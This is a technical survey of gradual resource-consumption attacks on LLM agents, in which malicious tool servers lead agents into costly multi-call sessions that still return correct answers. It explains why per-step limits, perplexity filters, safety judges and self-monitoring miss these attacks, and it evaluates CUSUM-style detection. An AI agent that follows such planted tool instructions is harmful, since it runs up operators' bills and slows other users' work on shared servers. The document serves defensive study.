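# Detecting gradual resource-consumption attacks on LLM agents

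## How small steps add up to a large bill

A gradual resource-consumption attack makes an LLM agent use far more computing time or money than its task needs, through many steps that each look normal. The user often still gets the right answer. An LLM, or large language model, is a program that produces text in response to text. An agent is an LLM that works in a loop, calling tools such as a web search or a file reader, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The attacks exploit the fact that the operator pays again at every step for nearly everything the agent has read so far, a repeated charge that is harmless in ordinary use.

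### The agent loop

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. They set separate prices for input tokens, which go into the model, and output tokens, which the model produces.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The host, the software that runs the agent, first combines standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request into an input. The model responds with either a request to run a tool or a final reply, which ends the loop. If it requests a tool, the host runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the input and sends the whole text to the model again. A session is one complete run on one task. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user, so a long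 session is not proof of an attack.

The host sends the earlier text again because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. In its documentation on conversation state, OpenAI describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless. It also offers to store the conversation on its servers, so the host need only send the newest part. This saves the host some work but no money, since OpenAI still bills all the earlier input tokens in the chain as input.

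Many tools run on computers that belong to someone else, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to them. It governs the exchange between host and server but leaves the host to decide what happens to a result afterwards. In *Persistent Billable State*, a study of how tool results turn into recurring charges, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out that the protocol's July 2026 version makes each request to a server stateless, while the host still has to keep track of the conversation. MCP recommends that clients check a structured result against the format the tool declared, but a result in the correct format can still be very long or lead the agent into more calls.

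A host could save money by deleting old results, but the agent often needs them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks, with two model providers and three policies: keep every result in full, delete the earlier ones, or replace them with short summaries that the host writes by fixed rules. When the task required a record from each step, the agent succeeded on only 2 of the 12 tasks with either provider if earlier results were deleted. With summaries, it succeeded on 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. In another version of the tasks, where the results repeated the relevant facts and added opaque filler, keeping the full history cost 21.2% to 35.9% more on average than the two alternatives. The sample is small, but the difference in success rates is large. An agent must keep some information from earlier results to be useful, and an attacker can rely on that.

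### Adding up the input

Let P be the number of tokens in the first input and T the number that each tool result adds, and suppose that all results have the same length. The first call then takes P input tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and the Nth P + (N − 1)T. Over N calls the total is

N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

The first term grows in proportion to the number of calls. The second grows roughly with the square of that number, because the host resends each result with every later call. In a session of 20 calls, the host sends the first tool result to the model 19 times and the last one once.

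With a starting prompt of 2,000 tokens and tool results of 1,000 tokens each, two calls take 2 × 2,000 + 1 × 1,000 = 5,000 input tokens. Twenty calls take 20 × 2,000 + 190 × 1,000 = 230,000. That is 46 times the input for ten times as many calls, even though every tool result is the same length. If the host sent only the starting prompt and the latest result with each call, the twenty calls would take 59,000 tokens.

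These figures are modest by current standards. Zhang and colleagues cite usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, showing that the average sequence length rose from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 by late 2025. The formula also leaves out the model's output, which the host normally adds to the history.

Compaction, a common practice, slows this growth. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation passes a set length, the host replaces it with a shorter version. From then on, no input can be much longer than that set length, so the total grows in proportion to the number of calls instead of its square. Every further call still adds to the bill, and by that stage each one has a long input.

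### What prompt caching changes

Providers also charge less for repeated text through prompt caching. If an input begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its stored computation for that part. According to OpenAI's guide to the feature, reading stored text costs a tenth of the ordinary input price on most recent OpenAI models and a twentieth on a few, while storing it costs 1.25 times the ordinary price. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation, reading costs a tenth of the input price on most Claude models and a fortieth on two, and the cache can hold tool results along with the rest of the conversation.

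The worked example below shows how this affects a bill, using prices for one of Anthropic's most capable models. The model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cache reads. *Prompt Caching*, Artificial Analysis' comparison of providers, lists $10 per million tokens for cache writes. The last column assumes perfect caching, in which the host pays the write price once for each token and the read price every time after that.

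| Calls | Total input tokens | Input cost without caching | Input cost with perfect caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | $0.04 | $0.03 |
| 20 | 230,000 | $1.84 | $0.25 |
| 200 | 20,300,000 | $162.40 | $6.03 |

The caching discount is large, about 86% at 20 calls, but the provider still counts the same number of tokens. Repeated reading accounts for 4 cents of the 25-cent bill at 20 calls and $4.02 of the $6.03 bill at 200. Bolin describes the computation needed to run the model as linear rather than quadratic when the cache is hit, but the provider still charges for each stored token every time the model reads it. Part of the bill therefore still grows with the square of the number of calls, though at a lower price per token.

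Perfect caching is also a best case. The prompt must match the cached text exactly from the first token onward, and Anthropic's cache expires by default after five minutes without use. Changing the tool definitions invalidates the whole cache. Bolin mentions that an MCP server can change its list of tools mid-conversation, and that a host that accepts the change may face an expensive cache miss. Compaction has a similar effect because it rewrites the text the cache has to match.

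### Three ways to raise the cost

Zhang and colleagues compute the cost of a session by multiplying each call's input and output tokens by their respective prices, then adding up the calls. An attacker can therefore raise the total by lengthening the retained input, making the model produce more output, or causing more calls.

In the 20-call example, doubling the number of calls adds more input than doubling the size of each tool result, because the host pays for the whole history again on every call. Doubling each result to 2,000 tokens raises total input from 230,000 to 420,000 tokens. Keeping results at 1,000 tokens and doubling the calls to 40 raises it to 860,000.

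A small number of output tokens can add a lot to the bill. Another 500 output tokens per call would add 10,000 tokens over the 20 calls, which would cost $0.40 at the price of Claude Fable 5.2, more than the entire cached input. Caching does not reduce the price of output, according to Anthropic's documentation. The extra output may be outside the final answer, in the arguments that the model writes for a tool call or in the reasoning that many models produce before they answer and that providers often hide from users. Since the host usually adds tool calls to the history, long output at one step also becomes longer input at the next.

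### The attacker's position

In these attacks, the attacker controls something the agent already uses. This may be a tool server or a skill, which is a package of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of work. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only what a malicious or compromised server returns. This attacker has no passwords, no access to the victim's files or internal network, no view of the hidden instructions, and no control over the model or its provider. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same assumption in *Beyond Max Tokens*. Their attacker can change text on the server but not the user's request, the agent or the model, and the attack starts only after the agent has called the tool for a legitimate reason.

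Approving a tool gives an operator limited protection here, because approval lets the agent call the tool but doesn't limit how much of its output the host will keep and pay for. Zhang and colleagues add that the model chooses its next step based on the state of the task, while the host keeps the running total of tokens and money spent. Unless the host passes that total to the model, nothing in the model's input shows that the session has become expensive.

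The user may not see the cost either. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) observe in *OverThink* that many applications are free or charge a flat subscription price, so the company behind the application absorbs the cost of extra computation. The user gets an answer and has no reason to complain. To recognize the excess in its bill, the company would need to know what the task should have cost.

A resource-consumption attack is gradual when it spreads its resource use over many steps, none of which is abnormal by itself. A task-correct failure is a session that gives the right answer but wastes resources on the way. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A gradual attack may use up the session's budget before the agent reaches the right answer. A single bloated response can waste a lot of resources in a session that still gives the right answer.

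Researchers usually express the damage as an amplification factor, which is the resources used under attack divided by a baseline that differs between studies. Zhang and colleagues divide a session's total input by the input of its first call. By that measure, the 20-call example has a factor of 115 (230,000 divided by 2,000) even though it contains no attack. Zhou and colleagues compare the output tokens of an attacked session with those of the same request on an unmodified server, so an ordinary session has a factor of about 1. Readers therefore cannot rank attacks by comparing factors from the two studies.

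### From denial of wallet to many-step attacks

Attacks that run up a victim's bill predate LLM agents. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defined them for serverless computing, cloud hosting in which the customer pays for the running time of each small function and the platform adds capacity on demand. A flood of requests that would take down an ordinary server leaves such a service running and uses up its owner's money instead. Kelly and colleagues also proposed a slow variant, the "leech", which triggers functions too rarely for firewall rules to catch and so resembles legitimate traffic. They noted that a usage limit protects the owner's money but can make the service unavailable, which gives the attacker an ordinary denial of service. The same problem arises with agents. Their evidence came from cost analysis and simulation, since nobody had publicly recorded an attack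 of this kind at the time. Academic interest grew slowly, and a search for peer-reviewed work for *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) returned only 30 records after duplicates were removed.

The first comparable attacks on language models targeted a single response. Zhou and colleagues describe several, including Engorgio and Auto-DoS, that use crafted queries to elicit very long answers. These answers are often off topic, and the model's maximum response length limits their cost. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) attacked agents instead, driving them into repetitive or irrelevant actions, with failure rates above 80% in several scenarios. Because the attack aimed to stop the agent from completing its task, a user could see that something had gone wrong. OverThink, first released by Kumar and colleagues in February 2025,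 avoided this visible failure. It places unrelated problems in material that the model retrieves, and the model spends hidden reasoning on them before answering the user's question correctly. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the attack increased reasoning tokens up to 46-fold compared with the same questions and clean material. In 2026 Zhou and colleagues moved the attack to the tool server and spread it over many responses. An attack on one response can produce at most the model's output limit in tokens, while an attack over n responses can produce up to n times that limit. They report increases of up to 658-fold, with the answer usually still correct. *Persistent Billable State* studied input costs, which arise when the host keeps tool results and pays for them again. Other recent studies that it reviews used circular arrangements of tools, or a doctored skill in a realistic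 agent installation.

### Families of safeguards

The safeguards that researchers have tried against these attacks differ mainly in how much of a session they take into account. A per-step safeguard judges one message, tool call or model output without the session's running total. Others follow the session as a whole. The main families are these:

- A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds improbable.
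- Self-monitoring means asking the agent's own model whether its current behaviour is suspicious and should stop.
- A safety judge is a separate classifier model that labels a piece of text, or a whole session, as safe or unsafe.
- A fixed limit is a preset ceiling on a session's tokens, tool calls or spending.
- A growth monitor checks how fast the model's input grows from one call to the next.
- A progress-tied budget is an allowance that the host grants or extends only after it has verified progress on the task.

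A safeguard's detection rate is the share of attacked sessions that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate sessions that it flags. The detection rate means little on its own, because a spending limit of a few cents would stop every expensive attack but also most of the long tasks people use agents for.

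## Why checks on single steps and final answers miss the cost

### Limits on single steps

Suppose a host stops any step that uses more than 2,200 tokens, where a step is one model call and the tool call that follows it. A session in which every step uses exactly 2,200 tokens passes every check, but by the 46th step it has used more than 100,000 tokens. In general, if the limit per step is c and the session's budget is B, a session can exceed the budget after slightly more than B/c steps without breaking the limit. Lowering c helps only up to a point, because the limit must still allow legitimate steps, and it then allows any number of steps of the same size.

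The argument applies to every per-step safeguard, including a perplexity filter or a classifier that reads one message at a time. Such a check treats a step the same way wherever it occurs in the session, so if it accepts one step that uses resources, it will accept a long series of such steps. To look for repetition, the host would have to keep a record of earlier steps, and the check would no longer be per-step. Repetition is also an unreliable sign. Some of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested changed the form and length of the tool results from one turn to the next, and others spread the work over several tools, so that the record of any one tool looked short. The host therefore has to add up resource use across the whole session.

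A length check also counts each tool result only once, but the provider bills for it again on every later call.

### Checks on the final answer

Many developers judge an agent by its output, and a gradual attack can take this into account from the start. Zhou and colleagues write the attacker's task as an optimization problem:

maximize E[C] subject to Pr(success) ≥ p_min

C is the number of output tokens the model produces in a session, and E[C] is its average over the user requests that reach the attacker's tool. A session succeeds if its final answer achieves the user's goal, and p_min is the lowest success rate the attacker will accept. A check that rejected every wrong answer and no right one would flag at most a fraction 1 − p_min of the attacked sessions. It would pass every session with a right answer, no matter how many tokens the session used.

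Zhou and colleagues' results for Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, show how small that share can be. On ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, the model solved 98.1% of the tasks with unmodified servers. Under attack it solved at least 96.2%, while its average output rose from 260 tokens to 81,830. A perfect answer check would have flagged at most 3.8% of the attacked sessions, compared with 1.9% of the ordinary ones. Qwen-3-32B's success rate fell further under attack, from 94.6% to as low as 80.5%. An operator who compared success rates over many sessions might notice that drop, but it would suggest an unreliable tool rather than an expensive one.

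More thorough answer checks have the same gap. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a verifier that recalculates an agent's stated total from its tool results. The verifier caught 60% of failed runs in one test with no false positives, and 96% when Dubey added a check that the agent had made every required call. It catches wrong answers well, but a session with a correct total, all the required calls and forty unnecessary ones would still pass. Any check of the final answer also comes too late to save money, because the agent has already spent it.

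### Safety judges and harmful content

A safety judge can read the whole session, unlike a per-step check, but it checks for harmful content, and wasted computation has none. The tool results in a gradual attack may be progress messages, tables or suggestions for another lookup. Zhang and colleagues note that in all the attacks they evaluated, the results fit the declared format and were plausible for the topic. Zhou and colleagues describe the harm as economic, and the two safety judges they tried flagged fewer than 3% of the sessions under their attack.

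An operator could instead ask a judge to look for waste, but the judge would need to know roughly what the task should cost, and the session's text may not show that. The judge would also be expensive to run. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares the costs of different monitors. A monitor that reads each message once needs input in proportion to the session's length, while one that rereads the whole session at every decision point needs input that grows with the square of the number of messages, as the agent does. A judge that checked for waste after every call would therefore read about as much text as the agent.

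### Local choices and the session total

The agent's own model reads every tool result and decides whether to continue, but it does not normally see the running total of resources used, so it may not notice waste. Zhang and colleagues call this weakness "local cost blindness".

Showing the model the total would help but not fully solve the problem. Say that a finished task is worth $1 to the user and each call costs 5 cents. If the model predicts that the next call will finish the task, making that call is sensible at the start. It is still sensible after 50 calls, when the session has cost $2.50, because that money is gone whether or not the agent continues. But the prediction has been wrong 50 times, and it rests on tool results that the attacker wrote. Zhou and colleagues similarly explain that self-monitoring performed poorly against their attack because the costly steps looked like a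 required part of the procedure, so nothing prompted the model to stop.

The tool server has information only about the calls it has received, and the provider only about the number of tokens it has processed. According to Zhang and colleagues, only the host can combine this information with the user's task and budget, and it also decides whether to make another model call. A check on the session's total resource use therefore belongs in the host.

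### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

A host that keeps a running total still needs a rule for when an excess is suspicious. Industrial quality control has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a machine that drifts slightly out of adjustment may produce many parts that each look acceptable.

Suppose an agent's ordinary steps add an average of 1,000 tokens to the session, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 400, and an attack adds another 400 tokens to every step. A traditional quality-control alarm flags any value more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means more than 2,200 tokens. Attacked steps average 1,400 tokens, so a step sets off the alarm only if it is more than two standard deviations above that higher average. If token counts follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, this happens about 2.3% of the time. Over ten attacked steps,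 the chance of at least one alarm is about one in five.

The ten steps are much more informative together. Ten ordinary steps use 10,000 tokens on average. If the steps are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 400 × √10, or about 1,265 tokens. Ten attacked steps use 14,000 tokens on average, more than three standard deviations above the ordinary average.

The host does not know when an attack will start, so it cannot choose the right ten steps in advance. E. S. Page published a solution in 1954, the cumulative sum test or CUSUM. It keeps a running score S, which starts at zero and changes with the cost x of each step:

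S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − 1,000 − 200)

The 1,000 is the ordinary average, and the 200 is an allowance set at half the increase the host wants to detect. In ordinary work the allowance lowers the score by an average of 200 tokens per step, so the score keeps returning to zero. Because the score cannot fall below zero, a run of steps that use few tokens cannot build up a negative score that would hide a later attack. During the attack the score rises by an average of 200 tokens per step, so it should take about ten steps to reach the alarm threshold of five standard deviations, or 2,000 tokens.

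Published tables confirm the estimate. For these settings, SAS, a statistical software company, lists an average of 10.38 steps before an alarm during an attack and 930.89 steps before a false alarm. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* uses the same settings but gives a false-alarm interval of 465 steps, because its version also detects unusually low values.

The table below compares the two alarms for increases of different sizes. The CUSUM figures come from SAS, and the others follow from the normal distribution.

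| Tokens added to each step | Average steps to a three-deviation alarm | Average steps to a CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 741 | 931 |
| 200 | 161 | 38 |
| 400 | 44 | 10 |
| 800 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 1,200 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

For an increase of 400 tokens, CUSUM raises the alarm about four times as fast and gives fewer false alarms. This advantage disappears when the increase is large enough to show in a single step. For this reason, *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures (Bourazas, 2026), recommends running both alarms together. The lectures also cite a 1986 proof by Moustakides that, with the allowance set to half the expected increase, no other test with the same interval between false alarms detects that increase sooner on average.

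Raising an alarm earlier in an agent session saves disproportionately many tokens, because the host resends earlier results with each call. If each tool result carries 400 extra tokens, a session that the host stops after 10 calls has used 18,000 extra input tokens. A session that it stops after 44 calls has used 378,400, which is 21 times as many tokens for about four times as many calls.

CUSUM is also very cheap to run, since the host only has to store one number and update it at each step.

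### Why agent costs are harder to monitor

The CUSUM figures assume that the cost of each step is independent of the steps before it, that costs are normally distributed, and that the host knows their usual average and spread. Agent sessions may violate all three assumptions.

The most obvious problem is that the model's full input gets longer with every call, even in an honest session. A host that ran CUSUM on this length would get an alarm in any session that lasted long enough. The host can avoid this by counting only the tokens that each step adds.

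Those additions may still depend on one another, since an agent that has just opened one long file will often open another. Bourazas gives the example of a CUSUM set to give a false alarm once in 200 steps, which gives one every 38 steps when the correlation between neighbouring values is 0.5. The same CUSUM raises an alarm after about 15 steps if the standard deviation doubles, even if the average stays the same. An agent's resource use may also occasionally reach very large values that a normal distribution would almost never produce. In the token example, one legitimate result of 4,000 tokens would raise the score by 2,800 and set off the alarm by itself.

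The usual remedy for correlated data is to fit a model of ordinary behaviour and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors, so the result depends on the model's accuracy. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) acknowledges a related difficulty in a monitor for text generation. The monitored signal depends on earlier tokens, so the test's formal limit on false alarms may not hold in practice.

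The false-positive rate is also highest for the long tasks that already resemble attacks. At an average of one false alarm in 931 steps, CUSUM would flag roughly 2% of honest 20-step sessions and nearly one in five honest 200-step sessions.

### Sequential tests on agents so far

CUSUM is a sequential test, which means it updates the evidence as each observation arrives. No published study appears to have applied a sequential test to the token use or monetary cost of agent sessions. The growth monitor that Zhang and colleagues tested compares each increase in input with a threshold and does not add up small excesses.

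The closest work is Dubey's, which uses CUSUM to watch for agents that loop, drift from their goal, make a series of tool errors or absorb corrupted content. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict measurements of the next step, including its response time and output length, and adds up the prediction errors. Dubey's reason for adding them up is the same as the one behind Page's test: during slow drift, each step remains predictable from the one before, so a check with a short memory never reaches its threshold.

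Evidence from real agent runs supports this. Dubey compared the monitor with a more lightweight one that had no memory on 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced failures. When the run ended within three steps of the start of the failure, the detection rate of the monitor with memory was only 9 percentage points higher. When at least nine steps remained, the difference was 40 points. These runs ended in failure, though, and an attack that lets the agent finish its task may disturb the measurements less.

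Dubey also found that after calibration on one model, the monitor raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs on another and could hardly distinguish good runs from bad. Calibrating it on the second model restored most of its accuracy. A cost monitor would probably also need a separate baseline for each model and set of tools.

Other studies have used sequential tests on a language model's input or output. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies CUSUM to the model's uncertainty about each token of a prompt to find manipulative text at the end. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses a trained version of CUSUM to find when a model starts making things up. In the cases it caught, it needed 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a method that scored tokens one by one.

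*E-valuator* (Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) is a method for limiting false alarms in long sessions. A separate verifier program scores each step of an agent's run, and E-valuator calculates how much more likely those scores would be in a failing run than in a successful one. It raises an alarm when this ratio passes 1/α, which is 20 when α is 5%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that this keeps the chance of ever flagging a successful run at or below α, however long the run lasts. The guarantee is weaker in practice because the ratio has to be estimated from data. E-valuator tests for failure at the task, so a task-correct failure would count as a successful run, and flagging it would be an error. The same method could compare the costs of honest and attacked sessions, but the host would need examples of both.

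### The precedent in cloud computing

Security researchers met a similar problem in cloud computing about 15 years ago. *Exploiting Cloud Utility Models for Profit and Ruin* (Idziorek and Tannian, 2011) described an attack called fraudulent resource consumption, which subtly runs up a cloud customer's bill over a sustained period. For example, an attacker might keep requesting pages from a website whose owner pays for every gigabyte that leaves the cloud. Later that year, Idziorek, Tannian and Jacobson (2011) studied how to detect this attack in *Detecting fraudulent use of cloud resources*.

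Idziorek (2012) continued this work in a dissertation, *Exploiting cloud utility models for profit and ruin*, and argued that existing defences against floods of web requests did not suit such a subtle attack. Idziorek proposed three measures that together separate fraudulent activity from normal web traffic, and a method for identifying the clients responsible. In the experiments, an attacker who had not seen the web log used to train the detector had difficulty imitating the regular patterns of normal visitors.

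This is encouraging because the detector compared overall patterns of activity with a record that the attacker could not see. Detection is harder for an agent's host. A busy website's patterns are fairly stable because they combine the behaviour of many visitors, while an agent session is one run on a task that the host may never have seen. A malicious tool server also receives the agent's calls directly and can learn something about normal use from them. The closest equivalent for agents might be to compare sessions by tool. If sessions that use a certain server suddenly need three times as many calls as they did last month, the change could stand out even when no individual session does.

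### Limiting the loss

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot fully avoid the host's usage records, because every attack must use a longer input, faster growth, more calls or more money, and the host can count all of these. The argument is strong when applied to the bill for a single session. A host that stops every session at $2 will lose at most $2 per session, plus whatever the last call spends over the limit.

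However, the limit has to leave room for the longest legitimate task. If most tasks cost 2 cents and a few cost $2, an attacker can multiply the cost of an ordinary task by 100 without exceeding the limit. The attacker can do this in every session that uses the tool, so the operator's total loss depends on how often the tool is used.

These attacks may also harm people outside the session. When Zhou and colleagues ran their attack on a shared server, unrelated work on the same machine slowed to about half its speed. The attacked sessions used 35% to 74% of the memory the server reserves for stored computation, compared with less than 1% in most ordinary runs. A limit that keeps one customer's bill acceptable may still allow this harm to others.

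Counting resources also does not show whether the host has stopped an attack or a long, honest task. For any test that looks only at resource use, the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the resource-use patterns of attack sessions and honest sessions. This distance is 0 if the patterns are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In the CUSUM example, an honest research task that needs 1,400 tokens per step sets off the alarm after ten steps on average, as the attack does.

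To distinguish legitimate patterns of tool use from maliciously inefficient ones, the host needs more information than the cost, such as what similar tasks usually require or whether the agent has made progress that the host can verify. Zhou and colleagues recommend building baselines of normal behaviour for this purpose.

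## Controlled tests of perplexity filters, self-monitoring and safety judges

Zhou and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, a self-monitoring prompt and two safety judges in *Beyond Max Tokens*, which first appeared as a preprint in January 2026. They attacked six models through a malicious tool server, then applied each safeguard to the same sessions.

### The experiment

The agents ran in an emulator based on Qwen-Agent, an open-source framework for building LLM agents. Zhou and colleagues adapted it so that every model used the same tool-calling loop, message format and stopping rule. The six models were Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen-3-32B, Mistral Large, Seed-32B, Llama-DeepSeek-70B and a GLM model. Each could generate at most 16,384 tokens per call.

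The tasks were 261 queries from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call functions with the right arguments. Each task was one user request that needed one tool. To remove requests that a model might answer from memory, Zhou and colleagues ran every candidate five times with Qwen-3-32B and dropped it if two or more runs made no tool call. Almost every remaining session therefore gave the attacker a chance to act. This suits a test of detectors, but it means the results do not measure how often an agent in ordinary use would call the malicious tool.

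Each tool had a benign server and a malicious one. Both used the same function names and argument formats and eventually returned the same result. The malicious server differed only in the tool's description and the messages it sent back. It delayed the result over several calls, each of which required the agent to write a long argument. Neither server contacted a live service, so the results were fixed placeholders.

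The query, model and final result were the same in both conditions, so the extra output can be attributed to the changed text. An automated search selected wording that led to long sessions but still produced the right answer. The search did not use the detectors, so the attack evaded them without being tuned to do so.

Zhou and colleagues compared their attack with three others. The first was OverThink, which gives the model an unrelated problem to reason about. The second repeated the OverThink text across six tool calls, as many as in the main attack, but used a benign tool server. The third used a hand-written version of the malicious server, without the automated search. They also tried token caps and call limits, which limited resource use but did not identify the attack.

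### Output and accuracy under attack

The table shows average output tokens per query. The amplification factor is the average under attack divided by the average for the same queries on the honest server. For attacked sessions, the last column shows the attack's success rate, and the share of correct answers is at least that high.

| Model | Test | Tokens, honest server | Tokens, attacked | Amplification factor | Right answers, honest server | Right answers, attacked (minimum) |
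|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| | BFCL | 195 | 77,052 | 395 | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Qwen-3-32B | ToolBench | 638 | 65,273 | 102 | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| | BFCL | 770 | 67,585 | 88 | 98.5% | 82.7% |
| GLM | ToolBench | 634 | 63,694 | 100 | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| | BFCL | 389 | 67,656 | 174 | 88.8% | 83.3% |
| Mistral Large | ToolBench | 127 | 61,354 | 483 | 90.8% | 81.2% |
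| | BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | ToolBench | 197 | 65,546 | 333 | 86.6% | 78.9% |
| | BFCL | 157 | 68,464 | 436 | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Seed-32B | ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | 90.4% | 84.3% |
| | BFCL | 950 | 90,298 | 95 | 98.0% | 92.4% |

Mistral Large has the largest amplification factor, 658, even though it wrote the fewest tokens under attack, because it needed only 87 tokens for an ordinary BFCL query. Seed-32B wrote the most under attack, 90,298 tokens, but its factor is only 95 because it also writes more in ordinary use. Across the table, token totals vary 1.6-fold under attack and 15-fold in ordinary use. The amplification factor therefore mostly reflects how few tokens a model normally writes, so the token count under attack is a better basis for estimating an operator's loss.

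At Claude Fable 5.2's output price, the output cost for Llama 3.3 on ToolBench would rise from about 1 cent to $3.27, not counting repeated input. If the model writes its 81,830 tokens in six equal arguments and the host keeps them all, later calls read about 286,000 tokens of old arguments in total, which would cost another $2.29 without caching.

Energy measurements agree with the token counts. The attack raised energy use by roughly 100 to 560 times, depending on the model and the test.

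Average success rates across the six models fell from 92.6% to 84.0% on ToolBench and from 94.1% to 84.5% on BFCL, larger drops than the word "stealthy" in the paper's title might suggest. Llama 3.3 lost only 1.9 percentage points on ToolBench, while Llama-DeepSeek-70B lost 19.1 points on BFCL.

The hand-written attack succeeded less often, at a rate between 50% and 64% for every model except Llama 3.3. Its output was already expensive, at 32,853 to 71,032 tokens per query. On ToolBench with Qwen-3-32B, the automated search raised the success rate from 51.3% to 80.5% and output from 37,425 to 65,273 tokens. An attacker without the skill or patience for such a search would cause more wrong answers.

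OverThink used far fewer tokens. Its averages ranged from 369 to 13,053 per query, and those of the repeated version from 725 to 15,426. OverThink was designed for systems that retrieve documents. This experiment had no retrieval, so the comparison probably understates what OverThink can do in its usual setting. It is mainly useful here for checking the detectors.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter runs a text through a language model and measures how well the model predicts it. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the perplexity is

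PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities, negates the result and exponentiates it. A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for random characters.

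Security researchers began using perplexity because some early attacks on chatbots ended in strings of nearly meaningless characters that an automated search had found could disable the model's refusals. A perplexity filter catches such strings easily when they make up much of the text, but less reliably when they are short, because perplexity is averaged across all the tokens. If a model assigns a probability of 1 in 10 to each of 90 tokens in a message and 1 in 10,000 to each of the other 10, the message's perplexity is only about 20. Scoring short stretches separately solves that problem, but it doesn't help when every stretch is fluent.

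Zhou and colleagues measured the perplexity of the user's query and the first tool response in each session and kept the higher value. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any benign tool description in the two benchmarks. They repeated the test using three small models to compute perplexity.

| Text | Scored by Llama-3.1-8B | Scored by Ministral-8B | Scored by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
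| Threshold (highest honest tool description) | 59.31 | 38.57 | 93.70 |
| OverThink | 17.23 | 14.98 | 18.79 |
| OverThink, repeated | 20.41 | 19.89 | 21.04 |
| Hand-written server attack | 14.84 | 12.15 | 16.70 |
| Main attack | 13.34 | 11.35 | 15.10 |

The main attack has the lowest score in every column, and none of the attacks comes near the threshold. The gap is smallest with Ministral-8B, where an operator would still have to cut the threshold by more than two thirds to reach the main attack's score.

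The result makes sense, because the filter measures how surprising the wording is, and an attacker who wants the agent to follow instructions has good reason to write clearly. Language models also helped write the malicious text, and one model's prose is usually easy for another to predict. The agent uses the extra resources later, when it acts on the text, so this use doesn't directly affect the score.

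The threshold is the score of the least predictable honest description, so the table doesn't show that the attack text is more predictable than typical honest text. Other honest descriptions scored lower, perhaps much lower, and the typical score may be above or below 13. An operator willing to accept a few false alarms might set the threshold at the level that 95% of honest texts stay under. Determining whether that would catch the attack requires the full range of honest scores.

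Setting the threshold at the highest of n honest scores has a statistical justification, because a new honest text of the same kind has on average a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it. With 400 descriptions, the false-positive rate would be about 0.25%. But the threshold came from tool descriptions, while the filter scored queries and tool responses. These are different kinds of text, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

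The attack changed tool descriptions as well as responses, but the filter did not score the changed descriptions, so the results lack the most natural comparison, between the honest and altered descriptions of the same tool. A host would hardly need perplexity to detect such a change, since it could store the description it approved and compare later versions with it word by word. This would reveal changes to the description after approval, but it would not help against a tool that was malicious from the start or one that changed only its responses.

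If attack text is unusually predictable, a filter might instead flag text that scores too low. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, and their scoring rule keeps only the higher of the scores for the user's query and the tool response. If the tool response is more predictable than the query, the rule would keep the query's score, which is the same in honest and attacked sessions. A filter with a lower limit would have to score tool responses on their own and avoid flagging the many honest responses that are highly predictable, such as status messages, tables with regular rows and standard error reports.

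### Self-monitoring

In the second test, Zhou and colleagues prompted the model to judge whether its own behaviour was suspicious and whether it should stop. The method is attractive because it requires no separate classifier or list of known attacks. The model already has the user's request and the tool results in its input, so it can in principle flag anything that seems out of place.

The prompt often led models to flag OverThink and its repeated version, but the detection rate for the main attack was usually close to zero and always below 3%. OverThink adds a problem unrelated to the user's request, while the malicious server's long arguments looked like part of the tool's procedure.

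Self-monitoring is also unlikely to help much because it asks the same model, with the same text in its context, to reassess a judgment it has just made. An attack of this kind consumes substantial resources only after the model has accepted and followed the server's instructions. A model that would have recognized the instructions as strange might well have refused them earlier, so the sessions that reach the self-monitoring question are the ones in which the model is least likely to flag them.

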